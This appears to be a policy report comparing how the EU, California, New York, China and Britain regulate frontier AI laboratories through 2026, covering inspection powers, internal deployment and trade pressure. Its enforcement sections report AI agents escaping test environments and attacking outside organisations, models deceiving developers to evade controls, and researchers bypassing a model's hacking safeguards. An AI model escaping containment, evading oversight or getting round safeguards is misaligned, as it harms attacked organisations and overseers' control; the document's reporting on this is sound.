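Copying EU rules can suit the EU better than the country that copies them. European companies would find it easier to sell in a country with familiar rules, and would lose less business to local rivals with lower costs. European officials would have more support for their approach in international negotiations. The country that adopts the rules has to find experts to inspect AI systems and lawyers to enforce the law. The EU can divide that work among 27 governments and the Commission, but a country such as Guatemala would have to do it alone.

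A small country such as Guatemala may get little protection from copying a European law. If foreign developers already sell their European version worldwide, Guatemalans benefit without a local law. If developers keep a separate version for Europe, Guatemala may have too few customers for them to offer it there, and a strict law could keep them out of the country entirely. The copied law would then mostly burden Guatemalan businesses, which had no say in its design.

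But writing a complicated law from scratch is also expensive. A small country that accepts the EU's certificates can let European inspectors do most of the checking, and its exporters save money if one set of documents satisfies both governments. Copying the EU's law makes most sense for a country that trades heavily with the EU and adapts the law to what its own officials can enforce. South Korea's light version may suit a country with developers to protect, though its tiny fines could make the law easy to ignore.

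Countries that copied the EU's rules early also had no results to learn from. South Korea and Vietnam began applying their laws in early 2026, whereas the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the EU's main duties for high-risk systems. Uuk notes, for instance, that the requirement for certain organisations to assess a high-risk system's effect on people's rights before using it will not apply until 2 December 2027. South Korea and Vietnam may therefore discover the faults in the EU's design before the EU does.

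### How the 2022 predictions have fared

Siegmann and Anderljung made their predictions from the Commission's first draft, three months before ChatGPT appeared.

| Prediction in 2022 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies are particularly likely to apply the rules for high-risk systems worldwide, for example in medical devices | Too early to judge, because the EU postponed the main duties |
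| Some general-purpose models will comply worldwide, if the law covers them and compliance requires early changes | Partly right: at least one leading developer uses a single safety document, but evidence of changes to training is lacking |
| Companies will apply some transparency duties worldwide | Unclear, because other governments also require labels |
| Bans will mostly not spread through companies | No clear evidence against it |
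| Other countries will adopt parts of the law | Right for South Korea and Vietnam; Brazil's Senate passed a similar bill |
| The US federal government is unlikely to copy the EU | Right |
| China may regulate some AI earlier or more strictly than the EU | Right, for instance on labels |

The forecasts about governments were the most accurate. Those about companies are harder to score, partly because they were cautious. A prediction that "some" models will comply "if" several conditions hold is hard to prove wrong, and one company's document is enough to count in its favour. A stricter test would be to choose a duty and a developer in advance, then check whether customers outside Europe got the same model as those in Europe.

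Siegmann and Anderljung's most useful guess was that general-purpose models might matter. The Commission's draft contained no specific duties for these models, but they noticed that the other EU institutions were discussing some, and that the high cost of building a second model could lead developers to follow those duties outside the EU too. They also expected some developers to avoid the rules by forbidding risky uses. OpenAI's guidelines for GPT-3 already barred customers from using it to help decide who should get a loan or a job. The final law partly prevents this kind of avoidance, because its duties for general-purpose models apply however customers use the models.

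They least expected an American state to share the EU's influence over frontier developers. They mentioned that California's rules might spread to the rest of the United States, but judged a "Washington Effect" unlikely because the federal government would not be stricter than the EU. That judgment was correct, but OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's rules as well as the EU's. If the EU repealed its safety duties, OpenAI would still need most of that document to do business in California.

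## What regulators can see and reach at frontier laboratories

The EU has the broadest powers to inspect a model, while California's law is clearer about models that a company uses but never releases. This is mixed evidence for the claim that a place governs badly what it does not invent. If the claim is right, the rules of California and China, which have frontier laboratories within their borders, should reach further into those laboratories than the EU's do.

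### When the AI Act applies to a model

The AI Act's duties for a general-purpose model apply only if the developer places the model on the EU market. According to the European Commission, this means supplying it there for the first time in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays for it.

Some duties under the EU AI Act begin before a model is released. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that a developer has to tell the Commission once it knows that a model it is building will rank among the most advanced. Once the Act covers a model, the developer must manage its risks during development as well as after release. The AI Office can therefore learn of a model before anyone in Europe uses it. Models that the developer never plans to sell are a harder case.

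### Models that stay inside the company

Companies often use a model internally before releasing it. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its release, according to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a memorandum from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. A company can also keep a model internal permanently. Internal deployment worries safety researchers because a company may use its strongest models to design their successors, and could lose the ability to check the results before outsiders know that the models exist.

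The Act doesn't mention internal deployment by name. The closest passage is in a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret a law but isn't binding by itself. *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems*, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, says the duties don't apply to a model that a company uses "for purely internal processes" if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) takes this to mean that the most powerful models cannot use the exception. But the recital also excludes models used solely for research, development and prototyping before their release, and a developer could argue that its unreleased model qualifies.

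Pistillo calls it "an open question" whether the EU AI Act applies to systems that a developer uses only internally, and sets out the arguments on both sides. The Act covers companies that put an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for their own use in the EU. It also covers users located in the EU and systems whose output people use there. An American developer whose engineers in Dublin work with an unreleased assistant might therefore have to comply. The argument would be weaker if only its engineers in San Francisco used the assistant.

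The main objection is that the Act refers to putting AI systems into service, but for general-purpose models it refers only to placing them on the market. Apollo Research accepts that a developer could use this difference to argue that deploying a model internally never triggers the duties for models.

Pistillo proposes a compromise between the provisions. The Act would not cover testing a model before it is put to use, but it would cover ordinary internal use unless the company had developed and deployed the model solely for scientific research. On this reading, the Act would cover a model that drafts contracts and screens job applicants for its developer, but it might not cover a model used only for AI research, the use that most worries safety researchers.

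The Code of Practice fills part of the gap. Developers that sign its safety chapter treat a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk and must report how they use a model to develop others. But if the Act doesn't apply to a purely internal model, the developer has no legal duty to write that report.

### What the AI Office may demand

Until August 2026 the AI Office depended on developers' cooperation, a weakness that became obvious with Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually skilled at hacking. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Anthropic turned down a meeting about Mythos with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the EU sought access for months before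 Anthropic agreed in June.

The Commission's powers to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) notes that models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three increasingly severe steps: the AI Office can demand documents and information, then evaluate the model, and finally order the developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

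The power to evaluate models is the most unusual. *Article 92* of the Act lets the AI Office test a model if the documents don't settle whether the developer complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. It may appoint independent experts and ask for source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials request the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. They can also make the developer switch off its logging so that the company can't watch how they test the model. If a breach seems likely and the danger is urgent, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

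The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, did not change these powers or their starting date. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, a category that would include ChatGPT. The amendments clarify the Office's powers to inspect companies remotely or on site, and let it recover its costs when it establishes a breach.

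A developer that deliberately or negligently breaks the rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's 7 percent maximum is for banned practices. Christoph calculates that 3 percent of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would exceed €9 billion. He puts the maximum fine for refusing to supply information or access at 1 percent, but ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* shows that it is also 3 percent.

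### The AI Office's staff

A Commission official told Joana Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 in its AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the safety team had just over 40 staff, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

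Soares reports that the Commission had only proposed 38 additional posts for the AI Office, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Some reports, such as *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks* (McNeil, 2026), made the office sound larger by describing the 38 people as a new team that would begin monitoring AI companies.

The AI Office can also call on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But panel members have other jobs, and the permanent team is small for the work. If 38 people divided their time equally among ten developers, each developer would have the equivalent of fewer than four full-time supervisors. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least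 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, which seems the only realistic plan at its present size.

### The first enforcement steps

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, counts more than 30 recipients but dates the requests to 1 September.

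By then the AI Office also had two serious incidents to deal with. In July OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that one of its models had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

Accounts differ on how the EU found out. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business site Yicai, relays a complaint from Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, that the EU learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an unsigned article, quotes a Commission official as saying that both companies informed the Commission before they went public. In both accounts, the EU relied on the companies to disclose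 what had happened.

The incidents also revived the dispute about unreleased models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the AI Office had asked both companies for more information because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the legal arguments in that report. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it a stretch to say that an agent's escape meant the company had put it into service. An unnamed Commission official agreed that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but said it could once an escaped model affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face, which has European customers. Officials compared such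 an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell's reading fits the Act's wording better for a model that has never been on sale. The Commission's reading is easier to defend if the agent also ran on a released model, because that model's developer already had duties under the Act. According to the unsigned article, the OpenAI agent used one released model and one unreleased one. Courts may have to decide, and if the Commission lost, the EU would be unable to act on some of the accidents that lawmakers had in mind when they wrote the Act.

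The Commission has put steady but limited pressure on the companies. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that it could recall a model "in extreme cases". On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control over models. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

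In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open within weeks. The Commission replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, it had neither opened formal proceedings against either company nor fined them. That isn't unusually slow. Christoph notes that in the first year of an earlier law, the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened several cases against large online platforms but issued no fines in them.

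American officials were no quicker, although OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. According to Bot Mutiny, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent the two companies demands for documents about safety incidents on 14 October. Virkkunen announced the AI Office's requests in Dublin the same day.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. A year before signing it, he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down.

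SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. The count includes later training to refine the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines such a risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

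Because the duties begin with training, a company can't avoid them by not releasing a model. As Pistillo points out, the law expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from "internal use" of their frontier models. They must also send a summary of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they and the office agree on another schedule. No provision of the AI Act deals so directly with internal deployment.

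California officials have much less power to check what the companies tell them. The law gives them no right to test a model or obtain its weights. They rely on developers' summaries and incident reports, and on employees, whom the law protects if they report a serious danger. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, whereas the EU could fine a hypothetical developer with $20 billion in revenue up to $600 million.

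Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. If a model deceives its developer to get around controls, that can count without hurting anyone, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The hack of Hugging Face may not have met either definition. Legislators working near the laboratories foresaw this kind of accident no better than those in Brussels.

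New York's RAISE Act is nearly a copy of California's law. The legislature passed a tougher version in June 2025 that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators rewrite it to follow California's law, including its threshold of 10^26 operations and its treatment of internal use. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's, and added a supervisory office in its Department of Financial Services. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027.

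None of the leading American developers has its headquarters in New York. Like the EU, the state regulates them mainly because their models operate within its borders, but it chose California's light rules over anything like the AI Act. Being far from the laboratories evidently doesn't lead every government to write strict rules.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override, or pre-empt, state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a budget bill. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws in court and, in the same order, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law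 that would replace many of the states' rules.

None of these steps repealed SB 53 or the RAISE Act, since a president can't annul a state law by order. The November 2026 midterms probably made pre-emption harder. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The Democrats are unlikely to remove the states' rules without replacing them with federal ones. In September two Democratic senators, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, had proposed a permanent AI Safety Board with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, Mills reports.

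If Congress overrode state AI laws without setting its own requirements, the EU would have the only binding safety rules for frontier models that apply to American developers on a large scale. The United States, which has most of the frontier laboratories, would then depend on general laws, such as those the FTC enforces.

### China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, as most chatbots could, the company must assess the service's security and file it with the authorities before launch. In practice, the filing works much like a licence. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had listed 302 services that had completed the filing.

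A 2024 technical standard explains how companies should prepare. They need at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from inciting subversion to discrimination and copying trade secrets. Testers put a sample of at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. The company must also check samples of its training data. Regulators can inspect a service after launch and ask where the training data came from and how the algorithm works.

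China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require AI-generated content to carry a hidden mark in the file's data and, in many cases, a visible notice. Online platforms must check for these marks and warn users about content that seems to be AI-generated.

Chinese officials therefore examine models before the public can use them, which the AI Office does not routinely do. But most of the tests concern content a chatbot might produce for the public. The measures have no computing threshold and exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a modest public chatbot needs approval even though a far more powerful model used only inside a company does not. Officials may learn about such internal models informally, since the state has great influence over Chinese companies, but the measures don't require companies to report them.

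The domestic industry seems to have had some effect on the rules. The April 2023 draft would have required companies to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The final version, three months later, required them to take effective measures to improve that accuracy, and added the exemption for internal use.

### The four sets of rules compared

| | EU | California | New York (from January 2027) | China |
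|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Placing a model on the EU market | Training a frontier model | Developing or operating a frontier model in the state | Offering a service to the public |
| Threshold for the strictest duties | 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California | Ability to influence public opinion |
| Internal use | Disputed | Covered, with regular summaries to the state | Covered | Exempt |
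| Access to evidence | Documents, staff interviews, source code, weights and testing | Published frameworks, incident reports and protected whistleblowers | Similar to California, with faster incident reports and a supervisory office | Tests and filing before launch, inspections afterwards |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, plus withdrawal of the model | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws |

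Of the governments in the table, the EU is the furthest from the laboratories and can demand the most evidence, which gives little support to the idea that a government must be close to them to write capable rules. Location matters more for legal authority. California can regulate a company because it trains a model there, whereas the EU needs a sale, a user or an effect in Europe. A developer that left the European market would escape most of the Act's duties, although an AI agent that broke out of the developer's laboratory could still attack a European hospital.

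Who owns the industry may explain some of the difference in penalties, since the EU's fines would fall mostly on foreign shareholders and California's on some of its own largest taxpayers. China can shut down a service at home but has exempted the work its developers most want to shield from interference.

The similarities come partly from copying. New York copied California, and both use the threshold of 10^26 operations that President Biden set in a 2023 executive order. In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. SB 53 did not adopt that idea, but the safety frameworks it requires closely resemble the Code's.

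Much of that resemblance comes from developers' existing voluntary frameworks, which influenced both SB 53 and the Code. To that extent the critics are right that a regulator depends on the inventors' knowledge, but California depended on it as much as the EU did. China's measures instead grew mainly out of its earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and they predate the final AI Act.

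### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has plenty of technical expertise but no law on frontier AI. The government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a £100 million taskforce, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute tests whether models could help people make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and tries to get around the developers' safeguards. By the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, some before release.

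All of this depends on the companies' consent. The institute can't demand a model, fine a developer or stop a release. At first several companies were slow to give it access, even though they had agreed at a 2023 summit to let governments test their models.

Even so, Britain has sometimes gained more access through developers' consent than the EU has under the AI Act. In April 2026 the institute published a test of Mythos, in which the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts, while the European Commission was still asking for access to the model. The Commission's power to compel access had not yet taken effect, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU. Anthropic may also have been more willing to share the model with a close intelligence partner of the United States, or with a body that could not fine it. But the institute had staff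 who could run a difficult test quickly and give the company useful results, which gives a developer good reason to cooperate.

Britain is an imperfect example of expertise without a domestic industry, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. The institute has recruited from this industry, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, who previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A government in a city without laboratories would have had more trouble finding such people, though they do move, as Irving, an American, did when he came to London from San Francisco.

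The EU has many AI researchers, and its privacy regulators became capable without a leading domestic computer industry. Frontier AI is harder to learn about from outside because its developers disclose so little. The AI Office's right to the same access as a developer's employees could partly make up for this, if it has staff who know what to look for. But the Commission normally hires EU citizens at civil service salaries, which limits its choice of people with experience at a frontier laboratory.

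Britain's institute can test only what companies agree to show it, and as of early December 2026 the AI Office had not reported any compulsory evaluation of a model. A good way to judge whether a distant regulator can understand a frontier model would be to see whether the AI Office's first evaluation finds a danger that the developer missed or did not disclose.

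## How economic worry, trade threats and withheld models change the rules

A regulator that depends on foreign technology may soften its rules for reasons unrelated to whether they work. It may fear that the rules are holding back its economy, the supplier's government may threaten its exports, or it may lose access to the technology. The EU faced all three pressures between 2025 and September 2026. Worry about competitiveness had the clearest effect on the AI Act, while American trade threats had little visible effect. When an American order cut Europeans off from two leading models, European politicians mostly called for more computing capacity and new alliances.

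### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changed

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. White & Case describe it as part of a broader package on digital law. Negotiators hoped to agree in late April 2026 but, according to a legal summary on Mondaq, missed that date because they disagreed about products already covered by EU safety laws. They reached a deal on 7 May, and the final law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun. The law firm Cooley lists the main dates.

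| Duty or power | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in hiring or credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, for example medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Hidden marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
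| AI Office's enforcement powers | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on systems that make sexual images without consent | None | December 2026 |

The Omnibus also narrowed some duties. Makers of machinery that contains AI now mostly follow the EU's machinery law instead of the AI Act's high-risk rules. An AI function no longer automatically makes a product high-risk if it only assists the user or improves performance and its failure would endanger nobody. Companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized now get some of the paperwork relief that smaller ones already had.

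The Commission proposed that companies no longer have to register systems they judged exempt from the high-risk rules. The Parliament and the Council kept the requirement but simplified the registration. They also restored a strict limit on using sensitive personal data, such as health records, to check a system for bias.

The new ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company may not sell a system designed for this, or one that foreseeably produces such images and lacks adequate built-in safeguards. The ban followed an outcry in January 2026 over Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had produced sexualised images of real people at users' request.

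### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The official reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which turn a general duty, such as making a system accurate enough, into tests that a company can run. Cooley reports that both industry and member states complained that companies would have to prove compliance without finished standards. The lack of standards explains well why the high-risk duties were delayed and those for general-purpose models were not, since developers of general-purpose models already had the Code of Practice to follow.

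The Commission had wanted the start dates for the high-risk duties to depend on when the standards were ready, as Zhang Rui, an economics professor, explains in a July 2026 commentary for the Chinese business site Yicai. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so companies that help write the standards can't postpone the duties by working slowly, although they could still ask lawmakers for another delay.

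The exemption for machinery and the relief for mid-sized companies fit the campaign against red tape that followed Draghi's report, and missing standards do not explain them. In *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) described the Commission's economic plan as "the logic of the Draghi and Letta reports". The Letta report is a 2024 study of the single market by Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister. She said that the Commission's 12 omnibus proposals, which cover many areas of law, were saving businesses about €17 billion a year. That is about 2 percent of the extra annual spending that Draghi says the EU needs, so even if the estimate is right, simpler rules can make up only a small part of his programme.

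Campaigners blame lobbying. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory accused the Commission of having "teamed up with the tech industry to deregulate the digital rulebook" (quoted in Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*). Companies asked for a delay, but so did governments, and both had a legitimate reason because the standards were missing. Lobbying may explain more of the Commission's proposal than of the final law, since lawmakers rejected some of the changes that would have helped companies most.

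American pressure is the hardest cause to assess. American officials had been threatening the EU over its digital laws for months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so the threats could have influenced the proposal. But the law left the duties for general-purpose models unchanged, strengthened the AI Office and added a ban that affects at least one American developer. If the Commission had mainly wanted to satisfy Washington, it would probably have started with the rules for frontier models.

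The ownership model described earlier fits the pattern better. High-risk duties fall partly on European manufacturers, banks and employers, while the duties for general-purpose models fall mostly on American companies. The EU relaxed the high-risk duties, which cost its own residents more, and kept the general-purpose ones. But missing standards would have produced much the same result, so the Omnibus can't show which explanation mattered more. The machinery exemption is slightly better evidence for the ownership model, because Europe has a strong machinery industry and the exemption is permanent.

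### Tariffs and other threats

In February 2025 President Trump told his officials to consider tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations that burdened American companies. That August the United States and the EU published a trade framework that capped American tariffs on most European goods at 15 percent. Both sides promised to deal with "unjustified digital trade barriers", but the Commission insisted that it had not agreed to change its digital laws. Four days later Trump threatened to impose further tariffs and chip export limits on countries whose digital rules discriminated against American companies.

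The threats became more specific that autumn. In September, after the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a competition case, Trump threatened a trade investigation that could have led to new tariffs. In November Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggested in Brussels that the United States could lower its steel and aluminium tariffs if the EU changed its digital rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called this "blackmail". In December the US trade representative's office named European companies, including Spotify, SAP and Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in America. A week later the State Department barred Thierry Breton, the former commissioner, from entering the country.

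Most of these threats were about digital taxes or laws on online platforms and competition. The AI Act was a lesser target, although Vance had criticised it in Paris. Lutnick made his offer on steel five days after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, so it can't have caused the proposal, though the earlier threats could have influenced it.

The EU's public answer, given by Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier on 1 July 2026, was that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. A law in force since December 2023 also lets the EU restrict another country's trade, services or investment if that country uses economic threats to change EU policy. Because the law covers services, the EU could retaliate against American technology companies as well as American goods.

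Alongside these refusals, the EU has sought cooperation. Axios reports that the EU sent a delegation to Washington to plan a dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. In late June the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. These steps give the EU more to lose in a quarrel with the United States, though they don't require it to change the AI Act.

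Threats could also have influenced the Commission before anyone outside it saw a draft. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, said that American pressure had led the Commission to weaken plans to favour European cloud suppliers (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). If she is right, the threats have affected Europe's industrial policy more than its safety rules. But this is only one person's account, and she wanted stronger measures.

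### Does the AI Act discriminate against American companies?

Nagrath argues in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (ITIF, 2026) that American companies bear a disproportionate share of the Act's costs because they supply most of the AI that Europeans use. American chatbots receive more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic, and Chinese chatbots receive 0.03 percent. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations, seven are American and one is European. Chinese companies therefore spend less on complying with the Act, which Nagrath fears will help them catch up.

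The reply is that the Act applies equally to every supplier. As Nagrath herself writes, it binds any provider worldwide whose models or systems reach EU users. Mistral has the same duties as OpenAI if it trains an equally powerful model, and a Chinese company that won half the European market would take on the same costs. American companies pay more because they sell more, just as a car safety rule would cost the most for the companies that sell the most cars. People wouldn't usually call that discrimination.

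A law that is worded the same for every company can still discriminate, because lawmakers can choose a threshold that only foreign companies meet. It is more reasonable to suspect this of the Digital Markets Act, since five of the first seven companies the Commission designated under it were American. The AI Act's computing threshold would do little to protect European companies, because any that wanted to compete at the frontier would have to cross it.

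Nagrath's argument about fines is better. The Act sets its maximum fines as a share of a company's worldwide turnover, including revenue unrelated to AI. Microsoft's revenue was $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year, while its projected annual revenue from AI was about $13 billion. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on general-purpose models is 3 percent of turnover, which for Microsoft would be about $8.5 billion, or 65 percent of that AI revenue. A company that sold only AI would risk 3 percent of its AI revenue for the same offence.

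This rule affects large, diversified companies most, and in technology most of those are American. It also has an ordinary justification, since a fine has to be large enough for the company to notice. The 3 percent figure is a maximum, and the Commission could answer most of the objection by basing fines on the harm done and the revenue from the model involved.

The ownership model also gives the American complaint some support, since EU lawmakers have little reason to count the costs to American shareholders. But Nagrath doesn't try to measure how much harm the rules prevent.

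### The June 2026 export controls

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but let only selected organisations use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to find weaknesses in important software before criminals did. The Next Web reports that euro-area finance ministers and the European Central Bank asked for access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems European banks relied on. No European institution could see the findings.

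On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that invited developers to show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out compulsory licences. A week later Anthropic released two versions of a new model. The public could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing members.

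At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. American export law can treat sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner as an export even when it happens inside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

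The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that older and weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion. But if it is right, the order did little to keep dangerous abilities from foreigners, who could still use the other models.

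The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). EU officials also held talks with the White House. Anthropic could not restore Europeans' access by itself, so for those weeks the EU had to bargain with the American government.

On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also refused more harmless requests. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) cites a letter from Lutnick saying that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate with the government on future models and report malicious use. Lutnick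 kept the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Foreign members of Glasswing still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic and the American government discussed who else could have it.

The United States stopped a frontier model within hours, although it had no general law on such models. The AI Act gives the Commission a similar power over the European market, but only after it has gathered evidence and followed a legal procedure. American officials did not explain their concern to Anthropic in writing. The company said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This case shows that an inventor's home government can act faster than a foreign regulator, but it gives no reason to think that the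 home government acts on better evidence.

### When the EU gained access to Mythos

Reports differ on the date because some treated an agreement as access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic was "set to give" Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Later that month, AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) said the EU had obtained access, and The Next Web included ENISA among the organisations the American order had cut off.

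ENISA almost certainly did not have the model yet, because on 1 July Regnier said the Commission was looking forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic to gain access, according to Axios. He confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, as AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic therefore agreed in principle around the start of June, and ENISA got the model between July and 10 September.

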